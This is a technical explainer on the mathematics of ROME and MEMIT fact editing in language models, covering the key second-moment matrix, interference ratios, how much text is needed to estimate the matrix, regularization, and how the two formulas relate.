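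Real keys probably share a direction like this. C is a second-moment matrix rather than a true covariance because it is computed without subtracting the average key, so the average key also counts as a shared direction. In GPT-2 XL, the nonlinearity removes most negative values, which keeps the average key away from zero and makes almost any two keys overlap.

Dividing by σᵢ is equivalent to rescaling the space. If each component along eᵢ shrinks by a factor of √σᵢ, the preserved keys are equally strong in all directions, and the interference ratio becomes an ordinary ratio of dot products between rescaled keys. This rescaling is called whitening. The squared length of a whitened key is its key score, so

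α(k) = cos θ · √(q(k)/q(k*))

where θ is the angle between the two whitened keys and q(k) is the score of k.

The ratio is not symmetric. Suppose a common key has a score of 1,600, a rare key has a score of 6,400, and the cosine between them after whitening is 0.2. An edit at the common key changes the rare key's output by 0.4r, but an edit at the rare key changes the common key's output by only 0.1r.

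Discounting shared directions also magnifies differences in rare ones. In the example with keys (10, 1) and (10, −1), suppose a rephrased prompt about the edited fact produces the key (10, 2) instead of (10, 1). The simple update would move its output by 1.01r, almost exactly the intended amount. The update with Σ would move it by (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 times r, overshooting by half because of a small difference in a rare direction.

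### The total cost

The squared change at one key is ‖r‖²(uᵀk)²/q². Summed over the preserved keys, (uᵀk)² gives q, as in the derivation. The total squared change is therefore

‖r‖² · q/q² = ‖r‖²/q

Replacing C with Σ multiplies q by the number of sampled tokens, and the same expression then gives the mean squared change per sampled token. In the rest of this subsection and the next, q is the score computed with Σ.

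Doubling the length of r quadruples the squared change in outputs across other inputs, and doubling the key score q halves it, so edits at unusual keys change other outputs less. Bau and colleagues model the keys as Gaussian with mean zero. Under that assumption, the logarithm of a key's probability density is −q/2 plus a constant, so keys with higher scores are less probable. In regression, the leverage of a data point is the score computed with C.

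The average of q = kᵀΣ⁻¹k over the sample is exactly D, whatever the distribution of the keys, provided that Σ is invertible and comes from the same sample. The score q equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ⁻¹kkᵀ. The average of kkᵀ over the sample is Σ by definition, so the average of q is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. This product is the D × D identity matrix, whose trace is D.

In GPT-2 XL, the average score is 6,400. An edit at a key with that score causes a mean squared change of ‖r‖²/6,400, so the root-mean-square change is 1/80 of the length of r, or 1.25%. When scores vary, the mean squared change averaged over many edits is larger than ‖r‖²/6,400, because a score below the average increases the change by more than a score equally far above it reduces it. For example, two keys with scores of 1,600 and 11,200 have an average score of 6,400, but their mean squared changes average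 ‖r‖²/2,800.

A shift this small should rarely show up in broad tests of a model, and after a single edit it doesn't. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, applied ROME to LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-weight model, and ran eight benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, reasoning and programming. The average score was 32.7 before the edit and 32.5 after. However, damage to a few facts would barely change scores on such benchmarks.

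### Large changes at a few keys

The average of α² over the sample is 1/q, which limits how many tokens the edit can change a lot. At most a fraction 1/(qt²) of tokens can have an interference ratio of size t or more. For a key of average score in GPT-2 XL, the output can change by at least half the size of r for at most one token in 1,600, and by at least the full size of r for at most one in 6,400.

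In a million tokens, that still allows 625 and 156 respectively, and these would be the tokens whose keys most resemble k* after whitening. For the Space Needle, they may well include tokens for other observation towers and other sights in Seattle, and a user would notice if facts about those changed.

The objective gives no particular inputs extra protection, because every sampled token has equal weight. The last token of "CN Tower" has the same weight as a comma, and commas are far more frequent. Moving 100 outputs by all of r adds the same squared error as moving a million outputs by 1% of r. Which does more harm depends on how strongly the model favored the right answers before the edit, which squared error does not measure.

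### An edit at a new key

The toy memory shows how the formula distributes a cost it can't avoid. The old keys are again (1, 0) and (1, 1), and W is the identity, so C⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] as before. This time the target key is not among the old keys: k* = (0, 1), with v* = (2, 1). The formula gives

- u = C⁻¹k* = (−1, 2)
- q = u · k* = 2
- r = v* − Wk* = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0)

The change ruᵀ/q is [[−1, 2], [0, 0]], and the new matrix is

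Ŵ = [[0, 2], [0, 1]]

The edited matrix maps (0, 1) to (2, 1), as required. The old key (1, 0) has an interference ratio of −1/2, so its output moves from (1, 0) to (0, 0). The old key (1, 1) has a ratio of 1/2, so its output moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Each squared change is 1, and their total of 2 matches ‖r‖²/q = 4/2.

The simple update, which ignores C, gives [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. The output for (1, 0) does not change, because that key is orthogonal to k*. The output for (1, 1) moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1), a squared change of 4. ROME's update halves the total squared change, but it also changes the output for (1, 0). A ROME edit will therefore change the outputs for some tokens whose keys are orthogonal to k*, so that the outputs for other tokens change less.

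The example also confirms that the old keys' average score is D. With two old keys, Σ is C/2, so every score doubles. Each old key then scores 2, which equals D. The target key scores 4, so it is unusual in this memory, and the mean squared change per old key is 4/4 = 1.

In general, the simple update costs

(k*ᵀCk*)(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)/(k*ᵀk*)²

times as much as ROME's. This factor is 2 in the example. It is never less than 1, and it equals 1 only when k* is an eigenvector of C. How large it can become depends on how unevenly the keys are spread. If the largest σᵢ is 10,000 times the smallest, the factor can reach about 2,500 for the worst choice of k*, though a typical key need not come anywhere near that.

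### Known relatives of the formula

The simple update, which is ROME's formula with C set to the identity, is a version of the delta rule. Irie and Gershman write this rule as W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ, where η is the learning rate, and describe it as one step of gradient descent on the error ½‖v − Wk‖². The step multiplies v − Wk by 1 − η‖k‖², so setting η = 1/‖k‖² removes the error completely and gives the normalized delta rule. DeltaNet, a sequence model that Irie and Gershman review, uses the delta rule to update a short-term memory matrix at every token. The 1972 memory instead adds vkᵀ without first subtracting what the matrix already returns for k.

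Broyden's method, a 1965 procedure for solving systems of nonlinear equations, uses the same kind of update. The method keeps an estimate B of the matrix of partial derivatives. When a step s changes the function's value by y, the new estimate has to map s to y. Broyden's rule picks the matrix that does so and is closest to B in Frobenius norm, which means adding (y − Bs)sᵀ/(sᵀs) to B. ROME's formula is also a least-change update, but with closeness measured by ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖.

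A closer relative is recursive least squares, which updates a least-squares solution each time a new data point arrives. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, build it into a transformer. For each token, their model keeps a matrix that stores the outputs of earlier layers for later layers to retrieve, along with a running inverse of the keys' second-moment matrix. Without its optional weights and forgetting factors, a write adds

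ruᵀ/(1 + q)

where u and q use that running inverse in place of C⁻¹. The denominator is 1 + q, while ROME's is q. The new pair is just one more data point, so the output for its key moves only q/(1 + q) of the way to the target. Giving the new pair a weight ω changes the update to ωruᵀ/(1 + ωq). As ω grows, this approaches ruᵀ/q, so ROME's edit is a recursive least-squares step with infinite weight on the new fact.

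### Interference across languages

The interference ratio should be near 1 for text that restates the edited fact, including in another language, and near 0 for everything else. Verma and colleagues took the English key of a fact as k* and computed the ratio for the keys of the same fact in other languages, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For German the ratio peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, so even there the German key received less than half of the intended shift. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 at every layer, and Chinese came between these and German.

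The rule that outputs move only along r adds another limit. Let r₁ be the residual of the English edit and r₂ the change that the German key would need. The edit delivers αr₁, which leaves a gap of r₂ − αr₁. Verma and colleagues write r₂ as γr₁ plus a part orthogonal to r₁, which gives

‖r₂ − αr₁‖²/‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖orthogonal part‖²/‖r₁‖²

The first term vanishes when α equals γ, but no value of α can reduce the second. The researchers found that the orthogonal part was the main obstacle to edits carrying over between languages. When they trained the model to align its keys across languages, α rose substantially, but the edits carried over only somewhat better and the model did worse on other tasks.

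The ratio also does not predict where edits succeed. Verma and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one. For ROME edits in English at layer 20, on a set of question-answering facts, the success rates were 76% in English, 83% in German, 63% in Hindi, 61% in Urdu and 51% in Chinese. Chinese had a higher interference ratio than Hindi or Urdu but a lower success rate. Urdu's 61% is also surprising, because less than 8% of the shift arrives there. In some of these cases the model may have already preferred the new answer before the edit.

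### Replacing C in a language model

By construction, C⁻¹ minimizes squared changes in the layer's output, but experiments are needed to test whether this makes an edited model better. The image-generator comparison by Bau and colleagues doesn't test this, because they never replaced C with another matrix.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) replaced C with the identity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They edited several facts about one subject together, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. They started from a variant of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once. The variant finds one value that serves all the facts about a subject. For a single key, the variant's update has the same form as recursive least squares, ruᵀ/(1 + q).

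Edited models answered correctly when a prompt repeated the wording of the edit but often failed when the prompt was a question or an instruction. To find out why, one study used 200 examples on Qwen to measure the distance between the shift the edit produced with the original wording and the shift it produced with other wordings. The average distance was 26.1 when the update used C and 17.4 when it used the identity. The study also added random noise to the target value and found that answers became unreliable when the noise exceeded 23.3 on average. The average distance was above this limit with C and below it with the identity.

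Liu and colleagues call this a "covariance trap". Different wordings change the key slightly, and C⁻¹ magnifies the part of the change that lies in rare directions. The overshoot at the key (10, 2) shows that this can happen, but their general proof doesn't work. It assumes that the change in the key, δ, is orthogonal to the edited keys after whitening, and concludes that the distance is large because C⁻¹δ is long. But under that assumption the distance would be close to zero, because the update acts only on the component of δ along u.

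The measured reduction might also come partly from a weaker edit. Multiplying C by a constant makes no difference in ROME, but with 1 + q in the denominator it changes how much of r the edit writes at k*. Replacing C with the identity therefore changes both the direction and the strength of the edit, and a weaker edit would by itself reduce the distance between wordings. The problem may matter much less for single edits, where the tolerance was 92.9, far above either distance.

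Liu and colleagues also argue that C isn't needed to protect other facts, because the keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 and an update along k* would barely affect them. But for keys of equal length, an average cosine of 0.04 means a root-mean-square shift of at least 4% of r. With C, the shift from an edit at a key of average score would be only 0.7% of r, since keys in this Qwen model have 18,944 entries. The average cosine may also be higher in GPT-2 XL because, unlike that model, Qwen and Llama multiply the output of their nonlinearity by a second set of numbers that can be negative, so their keys need not share a large positive component.

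The full method, RoSE, combines the identity matrix with a search for v* over several wordings of each fact. The table compares RoSE with the MEMIT variant on instruction-style questions. Locality is the score on facts that should not change.

| Model | Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unedited | 26.0 | 38.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT variant, with C | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
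| Qwen2.5-7B | RoSE, with the identity | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unedited | 22.4 | 41.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT variant, with C | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RoSE, with the identity | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

Edits work considerably better with RoSE. Some of the gain comes from replacing C with the identity matrix, since restoring C lowered the scores on both edited facts and paraphrases. Locality falls by 1.0 point on Qwen and 0.5 on Llama with RoSE, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 for the variant with C. RoSE's losses are small but larger on both models, as expected from an update that ignores the other keys, although the different search for v* could also be responsible.

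Comparable numbers for single ROME edits are hard to find, even though the published code has a setting that skips the multiplication by C⁻¹. A useful test would compare edits with and without C⁻¹ at the same v*, on both neighbouring facts and paraphrases, because C can improve results on neighbouring facts but worsen them on paraphrases.

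## How is the second-moment matrix estimated, and how much text does it need?

The second-moment matrix C isn't part of the model, so it has to be estimated before the first edit at a layer by running text through the model and recording the keys that reach the weight matrix W.

### From Wikipedia to a matrix

Meng and colleagues draw random articles from a Wikipedia snapshot dated 1 May 2020. They run each article through the model and collect the key at every token, storing the keys in float32, a number format with about seven significant digits. They cut off articles that exceed the model's maximum input length (1,024 tokens for GPT-2 XL), so the sample contains more article openings than endings.

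Because C is a sum of outer products, the program can add kkᵀ for each key to a running total and then discard the key. For GPT-2 XL, the total has 6,400² entries, about 41 million, which take up 164 MB. GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, has keys with 16,384 entries, so its matrix takes up 1.07 GB. These sizes stay the same however much text is processed, whereas storing 44 million GPT-2 XL keys would take about 1.1 TB.

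David Bau (user name davidbau), who worked on both ROME and the image-generator method, published a general version of the code for such sums as *Running stats objects for pytorch*. His code adds the outer products of a whole batch of keys at a time, then divides the total by the number of keys to get Σ. Adding whole batches reduces rounding errors. A float32 total doesn't change when the amount added is smaller than roughly one part in 17 million, so after 44 million keys, one more outer product of ordinary size would mostly be lost to rounding. For greater precision, Bau recommends converting the keys to a 64-bit format first.

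The code saves the finished matrix to a file and loads it the next time instead of running the model again. An edit doesn't change the keys at its own layer, so the saved matrix for that layer remains correct. It does change the keys at later layers, so their saved matrices become slightly out of date.

### Average keys and frequent tokens

Unlike a covariance matrix, this matrix is computed without subtracting the average key, because W multiplies the whole key. Take the two equally common keys from the earlier example, (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their average is (10, 0), so subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The resulting matrix has a zero for the first direction, as though changes along it had no effect on the outputs for these keys. But an update along u = (1, 0) that shifts the output for (10, 1) by r also shifts the output for (10, −1) by r. Subtracting the average would be right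 if the edit could also add a constant vector to every output, since that vector could cancel a shift common to all tokens.

Every sampled token has equal weight, so frequent kinds of token, such as commas, dominate C. Each key also contributes in proportion to its squared length, so a key twice as long counts four times as much. The edit therefore avoids directions that common tokens use heavily, even if small changes there would do no harm, and does little to avoid directions that distinguish one rare name from another.

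Sampling only the last tokens of names would give those directions more weight, but it would remove much of the protection for punctuation and ordinary words, which the model needs for every sentence. A compromise is to count some tokens more than others, which only requires multiplying their outer products by a weight before adding them.

Scaling C by a constant doesn't change ROME's update, as the derivation showed, but it does change MEMIT's, which uses a factor λ to weight C against the new facts.

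### 100,000 or 44 million?

Published sample sizes differ by a factor of about 440. Meng and colleagues write that they sampled articles until they had 100,000 key vectors. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) put the number at about 44 million per layer for MEMIT and treat this as standard for ROME too.

The 100,000 figure is probably the number of articles. ROME's published code passes a sample size to the routine that collects the statistics. In davidbau's library, a sample size of N means N dataset items, whatever they contain, and the library counts vectors separately. If each item is a Wikipedia article, 100,000 items with 44 million tokens average 440 tokens each. That is plausible for a collection where many articles are short and long ones are cut off at the model's limit.

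The running times also support the larger number. Gupta and colleagues report about 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU, or about 8,000 tokens per second for 44 million tokens. At that speed, 100,000 tokens would take about 12 seconds, so few people would need a shortcut.

The discrepancy barely matters for ROME itself. Even 100,000 keys are more than 15 times D in GPT-2 XL, and smaller samples give nearly the same results.

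### How many keys make C invertible?

C has an inverse only if the sampled keys span all D dimensions. The sample for GPT-2 XL must therefore contain at least 6,400 linearly independent keys, and a repeated key counts only once. For a single edit, the matrix that MEMIT inverts also includes the outer product of the target key, so it can be invertible with only D − 1 preserved keys, the minimum that Gupta and colleagues give.

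A sample of this size makes the inverse exist but does not make the edit safe. With D − 1 independent keys, some direction u is orthogonal to all of them. Unless k* happens to be a combination of the sampled keys, an update along u can change its output as desired without changing any output in the sample. The edit looks perfect on the sample, but for new text it may be terrible, because new keys have no reason to be orthogonal to u. (Null-space methods deliberately choose directions that the preserved keys barely use, but they find these directions from much larger samples.)

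This is overfitting, and under simple assumptions one can calculate how bad it is. Let the n sampled keys be independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero, and let k* be chosen independently of them. The edit uses the C computed from the sample. On new text, its squared change is on average

(n − 1)/(n − D)

times what it would be with the exact Σ.

We can see why by whitening the keys and rotating the space so that k* points along the first axis. The constraint then fixes the first entry of the update direction and leaves the other D − 1 entries free. The formula sets these to make the changes at the n sampled keys as small as possible, which amounts to predicting the first entry of each key from its other entries by linear regression. The entries of whitened Gaussian keys are independent, so the best choice for all the free entries is zero, but the regression fits chance patterns in the sample.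 The squares of its coefficients sum to (D − 1)/(n − D) on average, which is the proportional increase in the squared change on new text.

The squared change on new text is about double the minimum with 2D keys, 1.5 times the minimum with 3D keys, and 1.11 times with 10D keys. For a key of average score in GPT-2 XL, the root-mean-square change is 1.25% of r with the exact matrix, 1.8% with 12,800 sampled keys, and 1.3% with 64,000. A sample of 44 million keys is practically as good as the exact matrix.

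At n = D the average is infinite because a small share of samples give extremely large changes, so the median is more informative. For D = 6,400, the median is about 4,600 times the minimum, which gives a root-mean-square change of about 85% of r. An edit meant for the Space Needle would change the output at nearly every token by an amount comparable to r.

The factor is the same for any invertible Σ, because whitening removes the differences between one Σ and another. Keys with strongly correlated entries therefore need no larger sample, as long as the arithmetic is accurate. Dependence between the sampled keys, however, requires more text. Tokens from one article share a topic and often repeat the same phrases, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent keys.

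### Editing with less text

Gupta and colleagues tested small samples on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. They used MEMIT and EMMET, which extends ROME's exact constraint to a batch of facts. They did not test ROME separately because EMMET solves the same problem when each batch has one fact. Their small-sample versions, FastMEMIT, FastEMMET and FastROME, differ from the originals only in how many keys go into C.

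Building C for one layer from 44 million tokens took about 1.5 hours for GPT-2 XL, 6 hours for GPT-J and 8 hours for Llama-2. Because MEMIT edits several layers, the totals were about 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama-2. One pass could in principle collect the keys for all these layers, since the text goes through every layer anyway, which would save some of this time even without a smaller sample.

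They set the number of keys to a multiple of D:

| Model | D | 2 × D | 3 × D | 10 × D | 10 × D as a share of 44 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 12,800 | 19,200 | 64,000 | 0.15% |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 32,768 | 49,152 | 163,840 | 0.37% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11,008 | 22,016 | 33,024 | 110,080 | 0.25% |

The paper gives three times D for GPT-2 XL as 12,288 tokens, which is 3 × 4,096. The correct number is 19,200. Its abstract also states that editing is comparable with less than 0.3% of the original tokens, but this does not hold for GPT-J at the recommended ten times D.

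The facts come from CounterFact, a set of false statements that Meng and colleagues assembled for testing edits. One entry changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases to test whether the edit still works when the prompt is reworded, and ten prompts about other organizations that really are based in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbouring facts because their keys are probably close to the edited one, so an edit is more likely to change them than to change randomly chosen facts.

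Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the paraphrase score applies the same test to the paraphrases. Locality is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model prefers the true answer to the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. Batches ranged from one fact to 1,024. For single facts, Gupta and colleagues averaged over 1,000 edits, with these results for EMMET:

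| Keys in the sample | GPT-2 XL overall | GPT-2 XL locality | GPT-J overall | GPT-J locality | Llama-2 overall | Llama-2 locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × D | 49.9 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| 2 × D | 82.6 | 63.6 | 87.7 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 49.5 |
| 3 × D | 83.3 | 64.9 | 89.2 | 75.2 | 76.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 × D | 83.3 | 65.0 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 54.4 |
| 10 × D | 83.9 | 66.6 | 89.5 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 56.7 |
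| 44 million | 83.6 | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 59.0 |

The scores in the first row are all close to 50%, which is what a model would score if it had no preference between the two answers that each test compares. An edit that did nothing would instead give low efficacy and high locality. Meng and colleagues measured 24% and 76% respectively for the unedited GPT-2 Large, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL. The first-row scores therefore suggest that the edit has wiped out what the model knew about both answers, which fits the estimate that nearly every output changes by an amount comparable to r.

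Efficacy also falls to about 50%, even though the constraint fixes the output for the edited key whatever C is. This happens because the prompt's other tokens pass through the same damaged matrix, and later layers use the outputs for all the tokens to choose an answer.

Efficacy is back at nearly 100% in all three models from twice D upwards, and the remaining loss is mostly in locality. GPT-J loses 5.8 points of locality at twice D and 1.0 point at ten times D, while GPT-2 XL loses 2.0 points at twice D and none at ten times D. The calculation predicts this pattern of a collapse near D, a quick recovery and then a slow improvement. It can't predict the scores, because they depend on how large a change each fact can withstand.

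These numbers may not carry over exactly to ROME, which edits one layer, because the edits in Gupta and colleagues' tables change multiple layers. Their single edits of GPT-2 XL with the full sample reached an overall score of 83.6, while Meng and colleagues report 89.2 for ROME on the same model. The comparison between sample sizes should be more reliable than the absolute scores, since only the sample changes.

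### Why a smaller sample can strengthen a MEMIT edit

In several tests, FastMEMIT scored higher than MEMIT did with the full 44 million tokens. For single facts in GPT-2 XL, efficacy rose as the sample shrank, from 97.2% for MEMIT with the full sample to 98.4% at ten times D, 99.4% at four times, 99.6% at three times and 100% at twice D. Paraphrase scores mostly rose too, from 86.6% to 92.5%, but locality was 4 points lower at twice D than with the full sample.

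A small sample makes k* look more unusual than it is. For Gaussian keys, the key score q computed from n samples is on average n/(n − D − 1) times its true value, or about double when n = 2D. ROME's constraint fixes the output at k* regardless of q. MEMIT balances writing the new fact against preservation, and a larger q lowers the preservation penalty for writing the new fact, so MEMIT writes more of it. Lowering λ with the full sample would probably have much the same effect. The higher test scores from small samples are therefore no reason to prefer less text, but they suggest that the usual λ was too high for these tests.

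One apparent gain of this kind comes from an error in the paper. For single facts in GPT-J, the paper lists full MEMIT's overall score as 86.3, below FastMEMIT's 88.7 at ten times D. But the harmonic mean of full MEMIT's three component scores is 90.9. At twice D, FastMEMIT scores 85.5, which is 94% of the corrected value and just below the 95% threshold that Gupta and colleagues use.

### Llama-2 needs more

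At twice D, Llama-2 did noticeably worse than the GPT models. Gupta and colleagues say that EMMET keeps at least 95% of its full performance there, but the scores in their appendix meet this threshold at only one of the five batch sizes. For single facts, the overall score fell from 80.8 to 74.4, which is 92% of its full value. All five batch sizes meet the threshold only at four times D or more.

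MEMIT needed still more text. When editing one fact at a time on Llama-2, its overall score was 53.4 at D, 65.0 at twice D, 76.9 at four times and 83.8 at ten times, compared with 79.0 for the full sample. With small batches and small samples, the matrix could not be inverted, even though there were more than enough keys. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the keys are highly correlated. They fixed the problem by adding a small regularization term, whose size they do not give, and needed it only for batches of fewer than ten facts.

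Correlated entries alone don't explain the problem, because the factor (n − 1)/(n − D) does not depend on Σ. The sampled keys may instead have depended on each other more than in the GPT models. At 440 tokens per article, 22,016 tokens come from only about 50 articles, and drawing a few tokens from each of many articles should give a better matrix for the same number of keys. Alternatively, the computer may not have been able to invert the matrix accurately.

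### Nearly singular matrices

How accurately Cu = k* can be solved depends on the condition number of C, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. In the worst case, solving the system multiplies relative errors by this number. A float32 rounding error is at most about 6 parts in 100 million, so with a condition number of 10 million, the error in u could be more than half its length. Such a matrix is mathematically invertible but ill-conditioned, and with larger condition numbers the computed inverse may be meaningless. ROME's code allows higher precision for the statistics, which reduces rounding error, and converts the inverse back to float32 afterwards.

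Higher precision doesn't help if the small eigenvalues themselves are badly estimated. Suppose that the sample contains just two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001). They are linearly independent, so C has an inverse:

C = [[2, 0.001], [0.001, 0.000001]]

C⁻¹ = [[1, −1,000], [−1,000, 2,000,000]]

For the target key k* = (1, 0.002), this gives u = (−1, 3,000) and q = 5. A new key (1, 0.01) differs from k* by less than 1% of its length, but its interference ratio is (−1 + 30)/5 = 5.8, so its output changes by almost six times the intended shift. The arithmetic is exact, but the estimate from two keys greatly understates how much the second entry varies.

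Regularization replaces C with C + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. This leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and turns each eigenvalue σᵢ into σᵢ + ε. The factor 1/σᵢ in the inverse becomes 1/(σᵢ + ε), which is almost the same when σᵢ is large and cannot exceed 1/ε for rare directions. All eigenvalues are now positive, so the inverse exists even when the sample has fewer than D keys.

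With ε = 0.0001, the ratio for the new key drops from 5.8 to 1.23. But the outputs for the two sampled keys, which had changed by −0.2r and 0.4r, now change by 0.94r and 0.97r. The regularized edit barely distinguishes keys this close together, so it changes all their outputs by almost the same amount. This helps if the keys represent rephrasings of one fact, but not if they represent two different towers.

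The regularized formula solves a slightly different problem. It minimizes

‖(Ŵ − W)K‖² + ε‖Ŵ − W‖²

subject to the same constraint, so it also penalizes changes to the weights themselves. Equivalently, one can add D artificial keys to the sample, each of length √ε along one of the axes. In ROME, the edit still returns exactly v* for k*, provided that q also uses the regularized matrix. As ε grows, the result approaches the simple update. Regularization therefore covers the whole range between ROME's update and the identity matrix of Liu and colleagues.

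The effect of ε depends on the scale of C. If C is the sum over 44 million keys instead of the average, ε must be 44 million times as large to have the same effect. The scale of C cancels out of ROME's update only if nothing is added to C.

### How much text is enough?

Gupta and colleagues recommend a sample size of ten times D as a general rule. At the speed of their full run, a sample this size would take less than two minutes per layer for GPT-J instead of six hours. With it, EMMET's overall scores stayed within about 2% of its scores with the full sample, for all three models and all batch sizes.

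They left for later work both sequential editing, in which each edit starts from the already edited model, and the question of whether small samples affect the model's performance on other tasks. Testing either could reveal damage that is invisible after one edit. If 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL had residuals of equal length in unrelated directions, and keys of average score, their squared changes would add up. The root-mean-square change on other text would reach about 40% of the length of one residual with an exact C, and about 56% with a separate sample of size 2D for each edit. Spending a few hours on a larger sample is therefore worthwhile for someone planning thousands of edits.

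The experiments varied the amount of text used to estimate C but not the kind. More text of the same kind can't correct for a poor choice of source, because the formula puts as much of the change as possible into directions that are rare in the sample but may be common in other kinds of text.

An edit that minimizes the change on one kind of text can cause a large change on another. Suppose the key has two uncorrelated entries. The first has a mean squared size of 1 in both encyclopedia articles and computer code, while the second has a mean squared size of 0.01 in the articles and 1 in the code. If the matrix is estimated from the articles alone, an edit at k* = (1, 0.2) has u = (1, 20) and q = 5. Its mean squared change is 0.2‖r‖² on the articles, compared with 0.92‖r‖² for the simple update. On the code, it is (1 + 400)‖r‖²/25, or about 16‖r‖², compared with 0.96‖r‖² for the simple update.

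Real keys for code and for Wikipedia may differ much less than this. Still, anyone editing a model used mainly for programming can guard against the problem by including code in the sample. At ten times D, the sample for GPT-2 XL is 64,000 tokens, so adding another 64,000 tokens of code would take a few seconds.

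## How is ROME one case of a general objective?

In ROME, the new matrix must map k* to v* and otherwise fit the stored pairs as well as possible. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli call the first requirement memorization and the second preservation. They showed that MEMIT has the same two requirements and differs from ROME only in how strictly it enforces memorization. Their general preservation–memorization objective covers ROME, MEMIT and EMMET.

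### Old outputs instead of stored values

The preservation term in this objective is ‖ŴK − WK‖², which compares the new outputs with the old ones. ROME's derivation compared the new outputs with the stored values V. Both versions lead to the same edit if W is the least-squares solution for K and V. To see this, write the new error as the old error plus the change, ŴK − V = (WK − V) + (Ŵ − W)K, and square it:

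‖ŴK − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + 2⟨WK − V, (Ŵ − W)K⟩ + ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖²

The middle term equals 2⟨(WK − V)Kᵀ, Ŵ − W⟩, and the normal equations make (WK − V)Kᵀ zero. That leaves

‖ŴK − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on Ŵ, so the two versions differ by a constant and have the same minimizer under any constraint.

The toy memory with three old keys, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), confirms this. Suppose their stored values are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The least-squares matrix is the identity, with a total squared error of 3. The earlier edit, with k* = (1, 0) and v* = (1, 2), changes the three outputs to (1, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 0). The total squared change in the outputs is 6, and their total squared error against the stored values is 9.

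If W is not the least-squares solution, the middle term doesn't vanish. Minimizing ROME's original objective would then write the new fact and also pull the rest of W towards a better fit to V. That edit cannot be computed for a language model, because V is unknown. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, therefore assumes that pretraining left W at the least-squares optimum. The new preservation term does not contain V, so the assumption is unnecessary.

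### New facts as extra data

Suppose there are E facts to write. Let the columns of K* be their target keys and the columns of V* their target values, and let R = V* − WK* hold one residual per fact. MEMIT minimizes

λ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖² + ‖ŴK* − V*‖²

Memorization is now a squared error, so there is no constraint and no need for multipliers. With Δ for the change Ŵ − W, the second term is ‖ΔK* − R‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

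λΔC + (ΔK* − R)K*ᵀ = 0

and solving for Δ gives

Δ = RK*ᵀ(λC + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by adding the new pairs to the list of old ones and writing the normal equations for the combined list. MEMIT is therefore an ordinary least-squares memory fitted to the old and new pairs together. It spreads the unavoidable error across all of them, so in general none of the new facts gets exactly its target value.

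Only the relative weight of the two terms matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, 2026) give each term its own weight and note that ROME and EMMET are the limit as the weight on the new facts goes to infinity. Letting λ go to zero has the same effect. Replacing a constraint with a heavily weighted squared error is a standard technique called the penalty method. In the terms of *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), ROME combines a hard write with soft preservation, whereas MEMIT makes both soft.

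In MEMIT's published settings, λ is typically 15,000 and multiplies the averaged matrix Σ. The sampled text therefore counts as 15,000 tokens regardless of its length, while each new fact counts as one token.

Old mentions of the edited subject therefore make no difference in ROME, but in MEMIT each mention of the Space Needle in the sample works against the edit by favouring the old output. The effect should be slight, because in a sample of 44 million tokens each token has a weight of 15,000/44,000,000, or about 0.00034. A hundred mentions together weigh about 3% as much as the new fact.

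### One MEMIT edit compared with one ROME edit

For a single fact, K* is just k* and R is r, so MEMIT adds rk*ᵀ(λC + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one addition:

(A + bbᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹bbᵀA⁻¹/(1 + bᵀA⁻¹b)

Set A = λC and b = k*, and multiply on the left by k*ᵀ. Since k*ᵀA⁻¹ = uᵀ/λ and bᵀA⁻¹b = q/λ, the result is

k*ᵀ(λC + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹ = (uᵀ/λ)(1 − (q/λ)/(1 + q/λ)) = uᵀ/(λ + q)

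MEMIT's update is therefore

ruᵀ/(λ + q) = [q/(λ + q)] · ruᵀ/q

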